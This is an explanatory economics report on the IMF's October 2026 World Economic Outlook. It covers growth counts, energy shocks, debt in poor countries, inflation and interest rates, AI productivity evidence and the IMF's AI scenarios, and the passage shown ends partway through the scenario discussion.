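Press reports don't explain how the IMF counted 32 economies, down from 54 in April. An obvious way is to rank countries by their contributions to world growth, then add up the contributions from the largest down until they reach 95% of the total.

With PPP weights, China, India and the United States contribute about 1.8 of the 3.1 percentage points of world growth, or nearly 60%. The other 29 countries on the list contribute about 35%. All other countries make up the rest, and most of them contribute a hundredth of a point or less.

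This makes the count sensitive to small changes, especially when some economies shrink. The example below uses an invented world of six countries, whose total output rises by $100 billion in both forecasts.

| Country | Extra output, April forecast | Extra output, October forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $50 billion | $56 billion |
| B | $25 billion | $28 billion |
| C | $10 billion | $12 billion |
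| D | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| E | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| F | $4 billion | −$7 billion |
| World | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Countries needed to reach 95% | 5 | 3 |

D and E grow by the same amount in October as in April, but they drop off the list. Because F contracts, the growing countries together produce $107 billion of extra output, so the largest three are enough to reach $95 billion.

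Something similar probably happened in 2026. If no economy shrank, the countries outside the top group would contribute 5% of world growth, or about 0.15 percentage points. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar subtract a little more than 0.1 points, so the growing countries outside the group can contribute nearly 0.3 points, enough to include many small economies. The IMF's large cut to its Middle East forecast since April has made this effect much stronger.

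The fall from 54 to 32 is therefore weak evidence that 22 countries have stopped growing, and some of them may be growing as fast as the IMF expected in April. The fall is better evidence that deep contractions in a few places now offset growth in many others.

The IMF also said it had downgraded its forecasts for about 47% of economies. This figure gives every country equal weight, so a small island counts as much as China. That equal weighting helps explain how the forecast for world growth could be the same in October as in April while so many countries' forecasts fell. Some forecasts, including those for the United States and the euro area, hadn't changed since April, so the IMF didn't upgrade all of the other 53%.

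### AI readiness and sources of energy

A country's gains depend partly on its place in the hardware supply chain while data centers are being built, and later depend more on whether its businesses and governments can use AI. The IMF addresses this in a World Economic Outlook chart titled "AI Preparedness versus Energy Mix". The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores countries on digital infrastructure, workers' skills, innovation and regulation. Energy mix means the shares of a country's energy that come from fossil fuels and from other sources.

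IMF staff wrote that countries relying more on fossil fuels "are more exposed to geopolitical shocks". Combining the two measures ranks countries differently from a ranking by gains from the hardware boom. Denmark makes few AI chips, but it has good digital infrastructure and gets much of its electricity from wind. Taiwan has strong technology skills but generates most of its electricity from imported fuel. Ethiopia gets nearly all its electricity from dams and other renewable sources, but many Ethiopians lack internet access or electricity.

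The energy mix is only a rough guide to risk. The United States burns a lot of gas to make electricity, but it produces that gas itself. Ethiopia's hydroelectric dams don't protect its truck drivers, who use imported diesel. The amount of fuel a country imports would be a better measure of the risk that the war exposed.

### Why poor energy importers are worst placed

Georgieva said in August that the effects of war and AI depended on a country's exposure to energy disruptions, its position in the AI chain and its "macroeconomic vulnerabilities", according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026). Vulnerabilities such as high debt explain why the same oil price can affect Germany and a low-income country so differently.

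Poor households spend much of their income on food and energy, so they have little else to cut. Food is also getting more expensive. The war has disrupted fertilizer supplies, and a strong El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific that can bring drought and floods) has helped raise rice prices. IMF deputy research director Petya Koeva Brooks described both problems in an AFP interview, published by Geo News as *'No choice': IMF says developing countries must cut spending despite war shock* (2026).

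A falling currency makes the shock worse. Oil is priced in dollars, so if its dollar price rises by 41% and a country's currency loses 10% of its value against the dollar, the price in local currency rises by 57%. The weaker currency also makes each dollar of foreign debt about 11% more expensive to repay. South Korea can earn more dollars by selling memory chips, but countries that export coffee or clothing get no such help from the AI boom.

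Many of these governments were already short of money. Debt payments take 14% of government revenue in low-income countries, up from 8%, according to The Brussels Times' *IMF and World Bank express 'optimism and concern' after annual meeting* (2026). Gulf Times' *IMF/World Bank meetings leave developing countries with more questions than answers* (2026) gives the same current level but reports that the burden on developing countries had more than doubled in a decade.

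IMF officials describe the cause differently. Koeva Brooks said that debt had risen considerably after years of shocks. Georgieva said that developing countries' debt had fallen in recent years, but that rising bond yields elsewhere had increased their borrowing costs. If Georgieva is right, these governments would be cutting spending because of a problem that began largely in richer countries.

### Can they afford the IMF's advice?

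The IMF advises low-income countries to limit energy subsidies to the people who most need them, reduce deficits and restructure debts they can't repay. Igan also recommended investing in energy security, technical skills and digital infrastructure so countries could join the AI supply chain and benefit from using the technology.

Suppose a country with a GDP of $20 billion and government revenue of $3 billion spent $800 million on imported oil before the war, and the poorest 40% of its households use a fifth of the oil. A 41% price rise adds about $330 million to the country's oil bill.

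| Use of government money | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt payments | $420 million | 14% |
| Covering the oil price rise for everyone | $330 million | 11% |
| Covering it for the poorest 40% only | $66 million | 2% |
| Investing 1% of GDP in electricity and internet access | $200 million | 7% |

The advice on subsidies looks affordable because helping only the poorest costs a fifth as much as helping everyone. But the government needs a way to find and pay those households, and many poor countries lack reliable records. Everyone else has to cover the remaining $264 million.

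The investment is much harder to afford. Together with the targeted help, it would cost $266 million a year, nearly 9% of revenue. Because the IMF also wants smaller deficits, the government would have to raise taxes or cut other spending by more than that amount. Koeva Brooks acknowledged that the choices were much harder for the most vulnerable countries, but said "there is no other choice".

Debt restructuring could provide much of the money. If creditors agreed to halve this country's debt payments, it would save $210 million a year. Koeva Brooks argued that restructuring early is cheaper than waiting, but a government can't restructure without its creditors' agreement. Zambia defaulted in 2020 and didn't complete a deal with its bondholders until 2024.

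Critics in Bangkok wanted more from the IMF and the World Bank. Mauricio Cardenas, a former finance minister of Colombia, told Reuters that the two institutions had no specific advice on preparing for AI. That is a little harsh given Igan's recommendations, though these don't include a way to pay for the measures. Kate Pickett, a professor at the University of York, argued that tough reforms that increased poverty and inequality could cost countries more in the long run.

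Lawder (2026) reported in *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* that member countries had called for more support for countries facing short-term financing problems because of war and high energy prices. The meetings ended without new initiatives to provide it. Josh Lipsky of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, blamed fiscal trouble in advanced economies and domestic politics that had made development aid a low priority.

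## Does the AI boom push up prices and interest rates?

The AI boom pushes up both, though its effect on consumer prices so far looks small next to that of the energy shock. IMF staff expect world inflation to rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 4.7% in 2026 and fall back to 4.1% in 2027. They attribute the rise mainly to energy and food. The boom matters more for interest rates, because it adds to demand while energy costs are already raising prices, which gives central banks less reason to wait for inflation to fall by itself.

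### The inflation forecast

Earlier editions of the WEO had forecast that inflation would fall steadily toward central banks' targets, but the war interrupted that fall. Between April and October, the IMF raised its inflation forecast by 0.3 percentage points for 2026 and by 0.4 points for 2027, Xinhua reported. Half of the 2027 increase came after July, while the 2026 forecast didn't change in that time. So the IMF's latest worry is that inflation will last longer rather than peak higher.

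The IMF expects core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to fall from 3.9% in 2026 to 3.7% in 2027, according to ThaiPublica. If core goods and services make up 70% of household spending, this 0.2-point fall lowers total inflation by only 0.14 points. By this rough estimate, food and energy account for more than three quarters of the 0.6-point fall in total inflation in 2027, which fits the IMF's view that they caused most of the temporary rise.

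Core inflation hardly improves in the same numbers. World averages are high partly because a few countries have very rapid inflation, but the rich economies are above target too. The IMF expects core inflation to return to 2% at the end of 2027 in Japan and Britain, but not until mid-2028 in the United States and the euro area.

### How data centers make other things more expensive

Tenreyro told reporters in Bangkok that the AI boom, like the energy shock, adds to inflation. The boom raises consumer prices indirectly, by adding to demand for things that data centers and everyone else need, such as chips, builders, land and electricity. More expensive AI servers don't raise the consumer price index directly, because households don't buy them.

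This competition is hard to avoid because the spending is so large. Georgieva said on 7 October that AI investment, relative to GDP, would probably exceed what countries once spent on railways, electricity grids or telephone networks, according to IANS's *IMF warns of AI, energy and debt crosscurrents* (2026).

Higher demand raises the level of prices, and inflation is how fast that level changes. If companies building data centers bid up electricians' pay by 20% this year and pay then stays there, the boom adds nothing to wage growth next year. So AI investment adds to inflation only as long as it keeps rising or running into new shortages. IMF staff also simulated a worse case in which Asian hardware makers can't keep up with orders.

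### Memory chips and electricity

IMF staff singled out only one AI-related item in consumer prices, memory chips. They reported that core inflation had stayed moderate, but that goods prices in some advanced economies were starting to reflect a rapid rise in memory prices. Laptops and phones use memory too, and a factory that makes more of it for AI servers has less capacity to make it for other products.

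A large rise in chip prices can have a modest effect on inflation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a $1,000 laptop contains $100 of memory and the price of memory doubles. If the manufacturer passes on the full increase, the laptop's price rises by 10%, to $1,100. If computers, phones and similar devices make up 1.5% of household spending and their prices all rise by 10%, they add 0.15 percentage points to inflation. By comparison, if energy makes up 7% of household spending and its price rises by 20%, it adds 1.4 points.

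The evidence that chips are pushing up inflation is even weaker in the United States. Core inflation has risen there, but IMF staff attributed the rise mainly to a rebound in the price of travel services.

Electricity may be the more important channel for people who live near data centers. PJM runs the power grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. It pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and the price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $270 for the next year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed most of the second year's cost to data centers. For a household that draws 2 kilowatts at peak times, the increase adds about $15 a month if the utility passes all of it on. PJM set both prices before the war in the Middle East,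 so the war's energy shock didn't cause the increase.

Statisticians count electricity as energy, whatever raised its price. Some of the inflation that the IMF attributes to "energy and food" may therefore come from data centers' demand for electricity, so the split between energy and core inflation doesn't reliably separate the war's effect from AI's. Data centers probably don't change the world figure much, because they are concentrated in a few places, while expensive oil affects every country.

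### Two economies with different problems

A central bank fights inflation by raising its policy rate, the short-term interest rate it controls. Loans become more expensive, people and companies borrow and spend less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. This works well when inflation comes from too much spending, but badly when a war has cut off oil, because a higher interest rate doesn't produce oil and reduces spending in an economy that the shock has already weakened.

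A version of the Taylor rule, named after the American economist John Taylor, shows how much difference this makes:

policy rate = normal rate + 1.5 × (expected inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is how far production is above or below what the economy can sustain. The rule uses expected inflation because a rate change takes a year or more to have its full effect. By then, a single jump in oil prices has dropped out of the inflation rate. In the invented example below, the normal rate is 3% and the inflation target is 2%.

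| | Energy shock and AI boom | Energy shock only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation this year | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Inflation expected next year | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Output gap | +0.5% | −1.0% |
| Rate change due to expected inflation | +1.5 points | +0.75 points |
| Rate change due to output gap | +0.25 points | −0.5 points |
| Policy rate | 4.75% | 3.25% |

Inflation this year differs by only half a point between the two cases, but the recommended rates differ by 1.5 points. With only the energy shock, weak output offsets most of the reason for a higher rate. With an AI boom as well, inflation and strong output are both reasons for a higher rate. Igan made this argument in her interview with Yicai, saying that economies facing both shocks need tighter policy more than those where prices are rising but activity is depressed.

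The cause of an oil price rise matters to central banks too. They can "look through" a rise caused by fear (leave rates alone), but Igan said that the more lasting effects of actual shortages call for tighter policy. One reason is that when factories can't get gas, the economy's sustainable output falls along with its actual output. If both fall by 1% in the table's energy-only economy, the output gap is zero instead of −1%, and the recommended rate rises from 3.25% to 3.75%.

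Even a central bank that doesn't raise interest rates in response to an energy shock has to watch for second-round effects. Igan listed three signs: faster wage growth, people starting to expect higher inflation, and price rises spreading from fuel, fertilizer and food to other goods.

### What the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank did

The US economy resembles the first column, with 2.3% growth, heavy AI investment and inflation above target. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) raised its policy rate in September 2026 for the first time in three years, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high* (2026). President Donald Trump had demanded rate cuts.

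On 28 October the Fed kept its interest rate in a range of 3.75% to 4%. Its officials wanted more information before deciding how to bring inflation back to 2%, according to *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation* (Rugaber, 2026), but Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack voted for an immediate quarter-point increase. In September, officials had projected one more rise for 2026, and in late October investors expected it in December.

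Fed chairman Kevin Warsh doesn't think strong growth is itself a problem. *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation* (Rainey, 2026) reports that he said most of his colleagues didn't think the economy was running too hot, and that he argued rising productivity lets it grow faster without inflation. In the example above, if productivity raised sustainable output by 1%, the output gap in the AI economy would fall from +0.5% to −0.5%, and the recommended rate would fall by half a point even if expected inflation stayed the same. If Warsh is wrong about productivity, the Fed is keeping rates too low. The IMF has been more cautious than Warsh about counting on AI's productivity gains before they arrive.

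Rugaber also pointed out that higher interest rates won't easily slow the AI buildout or bring down energy prices. Spending on data center equipment is less sensitive to interest rates than spending on housing, partly because the equipment wears out so fast. If a company borrows at 6.25% instead of 6%, its payments on a five-year loan for servers would be about 0.7% higher, while a family's payments on a 30-year mortgage would be about 2.7% higher with the same change in rates. A company that expects huge profits from AI may ignore the difference, but the family may decide not to buy. The Fed can still reduce total demand by raising rates, but much of the reduction would come from homebuilders and homebuyers.

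The European Central Bank (ECB) had also begun raising euro-area interest rates by mid-October, according to Yicai. With growth of 1.1% and little AI hardware to sell, the euro area looks more like the second column, where the case for higher rates is weaker. But the shortage of oil and gas is physical and has lasted much longer than the IMF expected in April, so by Igan's reasoning the ECB can't just ignore it either. When asked whether the increases were a one-time adjustment or the start of a series, Igan said only that each economy had to respond to its own conditions.

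### Why long-term bond yields are rising

Central banks control short-term rates, but investors set the rates on long-term government bonds through the prices they pay. When investors sell a bond, its price falls and its yield rises. The yield is the yearly return for someone who buys the bond and holds it until repayment. A ten-year yield is roughly the average policy rate that investors expect over the ten years, plus some extra return for the risk of lending for so long.

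The AI boom can raise bond yields in two ways. If investors think it will keep inflation and policy rates high, they demand a higher yield. When technology companies sell bonds to pay for data centers, they also compete with governments for the same lenders.

IMF staff see AI as only one cause of higher borrowing costs. At the Bangkok briefing, they linked the rise in advanced economies to both shocks, which arrived while government debt was already growing, ThaiPublica reported. The WEO attributes a sharp tightening of financial conditions earlier in 2026 partly to worries about war-related inflation and public spending and partly to enthusiasm for technology investment. Governments are also spending more on defense. None of this shows how much lower yields would be without AI, and public borrowing would probably have pushed them up anyway.

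Higher yields are expensive for governments because debt is so large. Georgieva said that global public debt was close to its highest level since the Second World War and might soon pass 100% of world GDP, according to 中国证券报. The extra cost builds slowly, which makes the problem easy to postpone. If a government owes 100% of GDP and has to replace a tenth of its bonds each year, a lasting 1-percentage-point rise in yields adds 0.1% of GDP to its annual interest bill in the first year and 1% of GDP after ten years.

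The IMF is concerned that this could become self-reinforcing. If inflation lasts and central banks keep rates high for longer, governments, households and companies all pay more interest. Governments then have less money for other needs and are less able to respond to the next shock. IMF staff expect higher long-term rates and expensive energy to hold back spending and investment in Britain in 2027. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director in the IMF's capital markets department, listed rising yields among the main financial risks, Kurtenbach reported.

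### The IMF's advice

The IMF's advice to central banks became firmer during the year. In April, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then its chief economist, said that central banks could "afford to wait and assess" if the war was short and people still expected low inflation, according to the IMF. The war wasn't short, and in July the IMF reported that the worldwide fall in inflation had stalled and told policymakers to preserve price stability. In October, IMF staff wrote that policy would have to tighten further if commodity prices and technology investment kept adding to inflation, according to a summary by 中国证券报. AI investment, like oil, is therefore a possible reason to raise rates.

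The advice still depends on each country's circumstances. For Japan, IMF staff expect monetary policy to return gradually to normal after many years of very low rates. Igan also urged central banks to explain how they would react to different outcomes, without promising specific decisions. A bank could say, for example, that it would raise rates if wages accelerated and hold them if only fuel prices rose. Investors would then know what to watch, even though nobody knows when the Strait of Hormuz will reopen or how long the AI boom will last.

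The IMF also recommends that energy support for households be temporary and targeted, and that it leave market prices alone. In the earlier example, a family's monthly energy bill rose from $200 to $250. If the government caps the price so that the family still pays $200, the family has no new reason to save fuel. If the government instead lets the price rise and sends a poor family $50, that family can still afford the same amount of energy, but it saves more money than it would under the cap for every gallon it doesn't burn. Gourinchas wanted the law to set a fixed end date for such programs because governments find subsidies hard to withdraw.

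Broad subsidies also make the central bank's job harder, especially during an AI boom. If the government borrows to protect everyone's spending, that spending competes with data centers for the same workers and goods. In the example with both shocks, support that raised output by another 0.5% would add a quarter of a percentage point to the recommended interest rate, before counting any extra inflation.

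## Will AI raise productivity enough to justify the spending?

Building data centers raises demand only while the spending lasts, but higher productivity (more output from the same labor and equipment) raises output permanently. Investors' returns also depend on productivity, because businesses will keep buying AI only if it saves or earns them more than it costs. If productivity hardly improves, AI companies' revenue will fall short and they will have little reason to keep building. In a WEO passage that Roberts quotes, IMF staff wrote that investment had kept rising "in anticipation of higher expected returns".

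The evidence for those returns is mixed. IANS reported that IMF staff contrasted studies that find big gains on particular tasks with the "relatively modest effects" in data for whole economies. Both findings can be right, because a large gain on a few tasks is a small gain for a whole economy.

### What studies of single tasks find

In the most reliable studies, researchers give an AI tool to randomly chosen workers and compare them with similar workers who don't have it. Without random selection, the workers using AI might be the keenest or most skilled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that productivity gains usually range from 20% to 60% in controlled studies and from 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments.

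In a well-known 2025 workplace study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents, many of them in the Philippines, while the employer gradually introduced AI software that suggested replies. Agents with the software became 15% more productive on average, according to the World Bank, which also noted that AI sometimes helps expert users little or slows them down.

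In the experiment behind *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 language models. Each year of model progress cut the time a task took by about 8%.

Neither study shows what workers do with the time they save. A consultant who finishes a report two hours early might start another or go home.

### What the economy-wide data show

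US productivity growth has picked up. Output per hour rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so the recent pace is closer to a return to normal than to a boom.

The bureau's first estimate for the same year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower. Most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add only 0.1 to 0.3 points a year, according to the Canadian bank BMO. AI could therefore already be adding that much without showing up in the data.

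The timing of the productivity pickup is evidence that AI did not start it. In a paper for the American think tank EIG (2026), the economist Chad Syverson notes that the pickup began when AI investment was still small. Workers were also changing jobs and starting businesses more often as the pandemic ended. Syverson thinks AI may be contributing now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives another explanation, that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from less productive industries, which raised average productivity.

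Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the pickup in national productivity growth. AI may not have caused the faster growth in those industries either, since software companies tend to adopt new tools early and had fast productivity growth before generative AI.

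A more favorable estimate comes from asking workers how much time AI saves them. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis calculated that the savings equaled 1.6% of all work hours, which would raise labor productivity by about 1.3%, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). But workers may misjudge how much time they save, and the calculation assumes they use that time productively.

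The IMF has been cautious. In January 2026, it estimated that wider use of AI could add up to 0.3 percentage points to world growth that year (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*). In April, Gourinchas said that "we don't yet see productivity gains at a macro level" (Lokmat Times, 2026).

### How a 25% gain becomes a 1% gain

The effect on the whole economy depends on three numbers:

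time saved overall = time saved on suitable tasks × share of work that is suitable × share of businesses using AI

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). If AI saves these businesses 25% of the time on suitable tasks, and those tasks make up 20% of their work, they save 5% of their working time, or about 1.25% of working time across all businesses.

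The share of U.S. firms using AI has risen to a quarter. It ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Older figures aren't comparable because the survey asked only about AI in producing goods or services until November 2025, when it began asking about any business function, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026).

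Counting businesses equally understates the share of workers at firms that use AI, because large firms adopt it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but those firms employed 32% of workers. If the same ratio still holds, the quarter of businesses that use AI would employ about 44% of workers, and the time saved would be 2.2%. But the study also found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. If workers at adopting firms use AI, on average, for only half the tasks it suits, the saving falls to 1.1%. The St. Louis estimate of 1.6% is in the middle of this range.

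The next table shows how the total could grow. The numbers are illustrative except for the quarter of businesses.

| | AI in 2026 | Same AI, wider use | Better AI, wider use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time saved on suitable tasks | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of work that is suitable | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of businesses using AI | 25% | 80% | 80% |
| Time saved overall | 1.25% | 4% | 16% |

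These figures measure the level of savings, so AI adds to growth only while the savings keep rising. For AI to add half a percentage point to growth each year for a decade, as Georgieva estimates, the total saving would have to reach about 5%. Spreading 2026's tools to most businesses would achieve much of that saving in a rich country, but less in countries where fewer people work at computers.

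### Why economists' estimates differ so much

Economists make long-term estimates with the same kind of multiplication. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, calculated in 2024 that AI could help with less than 5% of tasks in the US economy and raise productivity on those tasks by about 14%, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How AI is changing work and boosting economic productivity*. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of at most 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

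*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* estimates that AI could raise productivity by nearly 20% over ten years. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI could do (19.9%) by the productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%) and by labor's share of costs (57%). The 175.1% is a projection for future models, not an experimental result, and the calculation assumes that businesses use AI for every task it could do.

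The result also depends on whether one measures the gain as extra output per hour or as time saved. A worker who becomes 175% more productive finishes an hour's work in about 22 minutes, which saves 64% of the time. Using 64% in the formula gives a gain of 7% over ten years. That figure is better if the economy still needs the same mix of tasks, because the saved time has to go into work that AI hasn't sped up.

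Other estimates are in between. In September 2026 IMF staff told European finance ministers that AI could raise Europe's productivity by about 1% over five years. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated the gain in US labor productivity at 1.8 points a year. It then lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for tasks on which Claude fails. BMO noted that Anthropic has an interest in an optimistic answer, but the reduction is a reason to take the later estimate more seriously.

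### What does "40% of jobs" mean?

Georgieva said in Bangkok that AI would over time affect around 40% of the world's jobs, "either augmented or downgraded or eliminated", and called it "a slow moving tsunami", Kurtenbach reported.

The 40% figure measures exposure to AI. IMF researchers compared the abilities each occupation requires with what AI can do, then counted the people in occupations with a large overlap. The figure includes both a doctor who reads scans faster with AI and a clerk whom AI replaces. The IMF describes the affected jobs as "not necessarily eliminated, but changed" in a text reposted by the business group EACCNY. The share is about 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or do other manual work.

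Exposure is also a poor measure of how much of a job AI can do. If 60% of US jobs are exposed, AI would have to help with a third of the work in them to reach the 20% in the example above.

Growth also depends on whether workers replaced by AI find other jobs. If an insurer uses AI to handle the same claims with nine clerks instead of ten, its output per clerk rises by 11%, but GDP rises only if the tenth clerk finds other work. Georgieva wrote that AI had so far not visibly affected the job market as a whole, although IMF research on Asia and the Pacific found that employers' demand for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by about 10%.

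### The case for larger and faster gains

Studies of AI go out of date quickly. The customer-support software in the 2025 study ran on a language model from about 2020, and later models can do far more. If models keep cutting task times by 8% a year, a task will take a third less time after five years, even if nobody learns to use AI better. Better models also make AI useful for more tasks, so two of the three numbers in the formula rise together.

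People are also adopting AI quickly. The Nightly reported that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier.

The largest gains would come from AI that does research. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish inventions whose effect on growth fades once everyone has them from those that keep leading to further inventions. The same economists used the light bulb as an example of the first kind in an earlier paper, according to Fortune (2025). The light bulb permanently raised output by letting people work after dark, but growth returned to its old rate once every workplace had electric light. The microscope is an example of the second kind because it helped scientists make new discoveries for centuries.

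Suppose one version of AI raises output by 5% over ten years and then stops adding to growth, while another speeds up research and adds half a percentage point to growth every year. After ten years, output is about 5% higher in both cases. After thirty, it is still 5% higher in the first case but 16% higher in the second. AI systems already write research code and prove new theorems, which favors the second case, but a new drug or battery still needs physical trials and factories before it raises output.

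### The case for smaller and slower gains

Businesses may take a long time to reorganize around AI. According to the World Bank, electrification may eventually have added about 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth in Europe, but the transition took decades because companies had to redesign their factories. Computers and the internet spread faster and added about 0.5 points.

Productivity can dip at first, while companies spend money and staff time on changes that haven't paid off yet. Economists call this pattern the J-curve. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) suggests that share prices may already reflect the later gains before the economy has got through the early costs.

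Some work won't speed up much, however good the models become. According to IMF staff, energy supplies, data center capacity and tasks that must be done in person limit the gains. As AI makes some services cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on services such as nursing and haircuts, where productivity grows slowly. Rapid progress in software then has less and less effect on average productivity growth.

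AI adoption so far looks much faster than electrification was, so the productivity gains seem unlikely to take several decades. A wait of five or ten years is quite possible and could still be too long for the people who paid for the servers.

### Would the gains pay for the data centers?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to $740 billion in 2026. If they keep spending that much every year, AI's users would have to pay at least as much each year through subscriptions, computing fees or advertising. The table compares that amount with the extra output AI might produce after ten years, based on current world output of about $120 trillion.

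| AI's addition to yearly growth | Extra world output after ten years | Share needed to cover $740 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu's US estimate) | $0.8 trillion | 88% |
| 0.2 points | $2.4 trillion | 31% |
| 0.5 points (Georgieva's estimate) | $6 trillion | 12% |
| 1 point | $12 trillion | 6% |

The spending looks affordable by the mid-2030s if Georgieva is right, but almost certainly not if Acemoglu is, because AI companies would then have to collect nearly all the benefit from their products. The calculation leaves out electricity, staff, other builders and any profit, so the shares they would need to collect are probably higher in both cases.

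Waiting ten years is a problem even in the favorable case. After two years of growth at an extra half a percentage point a year, output would be only $1.2 trillion higher, and the companies would need 62% of that gain to justify their spending.

By then many of the servers would be getting old. Chips usually become obsolete before they wear out, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity and customers stop paying much for the old ones. Companies disagree about how soon that happens. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half.

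Equipment with a shorter life must earn more each year to give investors the same return. To earn a 10% yearly return on $100 of equipment, its owner needs about $26 a year after running costs if the equipment lasts five years, and about $40 if it lasts three. The same $100 spent on a railway line that lasts forty years needs to earn only about $10 a year.

Rapid progress in AI can raise productivity and still hurt investors. If each new generation of chips makes AI much cheaper, customers gain and the owners of older chips have to charge less. Martin Wolf of the Financial Times, whom Roberts quotes, made a similar distinction when he warned that AI "might not work out financially on the hoped-for scale".

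US businesses are keeping a large part of what they produce. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But if several AI companies offer similar models, a bank that saves money with AI can choose the cheapest and keep most of the savings instead of passing them on to the company that sold it the software.

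## What do the IMF's three AI scenarios show?

The worst of the October WEO's three AI scenarios puts world GDP 1.1% below the baseline in 2028, and the best puts it 0.6% above the baseline in 2029. The baseline lies between them because it assumes the AI boom moderates without collapsing. IMF staff stressed that the scenarios aren't forecasts and didn't say which was most likely, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

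The scenarios are in Box 1.2 of the WEO, which covers risks to the baseline. Most of the figures below come from Yicai's introduction to its interview with Igan.

| | Strong returns | Capacity bottlenecks | Market correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main assumption | Total factor productivity rises 0.8% over ten years | Asian suppliers can't keep up with hardware orders | US shares fall 20% and borrowing becomes harder |
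| World GDP compared with baseline | +0.6% by 2029 | +0.2% by 2029 | −1.1% by 2028 |
| Other results | China's GDP +0.7% by 2029 | By 2028, US inflation +0.4 points; US policy rate about +0.7 points | By 2028, US GDP −1.8%; GDP of Asia's AI suppliers −1.7% |

### How IMF staff build a scenario

IMF staff start with a model of the world economy that matches the baseline. They change some assumptions, run the model again and compare the two results:

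effect on GDP = (GDP in the scenario ÷ GDP in the baseline − 1) × 100

If world GDP in 2028 is $130 trillion in the baseline and $128.6 trillion in the scenario, the effect is −1.1%. GDP can be below the baseline and still be growing.

In past editions, IMF staff used the Group of Twenty (G20) model for this box, and they probably used it or a closely related model in October 2026. The G20 model has separate equations for each G20 country and puts other economies into regional groups. Trade, commodity prices and exchange rates connect them. When share prices fall in the model, households spend less, companies invest less and other countries export less. Central banks then change interest rates according to a rule similar to the Taylor rule.

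The G20 model is useful for following a shock from one country to another, which is hard to do by adding up spending. Its results depend on what staff put in. The model calculates what a 20% fall in share prices would do, given assumptions about how households, companies and central banks respond, but it doesn't calculate how likely that fall is.

### Strong returns

In this scenario, companies build more AI infrastructure than in the baseline, and AI raises productivity more and sooner, according to 中国证券报. Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital, rises by 0.8% over ten years, with two-thirds of the gain in the first five. That is about 0.11% a year for the first five years and 0.05% a year for the next five.

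Higher productivity lets a company produce more with the same staff and machines. New equipment then becomes more profitable, so the company buys more of it, which raises output again. Households that expect higher incomes also start spending more.

If the productivity gains begin in 2027, they reach about 0.3% by 2029 and account for half of the 0.6% rise in GDP. The other half must come from extra investment and spending. In the long run, GDP is almost 1% higher. Inflation stays moderate because the economy's capacity grows along with demand.

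The United States and Asia gain the most. China's GDP is 0.7% higher by 2029, thanks to more investment at home and its central position in Asian supply chains.

These gains are small for a scenario called "strong returns". Georgieva's estimate of 5% more world output after a decade is about five times as large, and the 0.8% rise in productivity is close to Acemoglu's skeptical 0.7% for the United States. The scenario's figures exclude any AI gains already in the baseline, but those seem to be small. The July *World Economic Outlook Update* assumed "no exogenous boost to productivity growth", meaning that IMF staff hadn't added a separate AI gain to their forecast. So the scenario is better read as a modest improvement on the baseline than as the most AI could achieve.

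### Capacity bottlenecks

AI also turns out to be useful in this scenario, but Asian manufacturers can't produce enough hardware. Companies spend as much as planned but get less for it. If a company has budgeted $100 billion for servers and their price rises by 25%, it can buy only 80% as many. Its customers then have to wait for some of the computing power, and the productivity gains come later.

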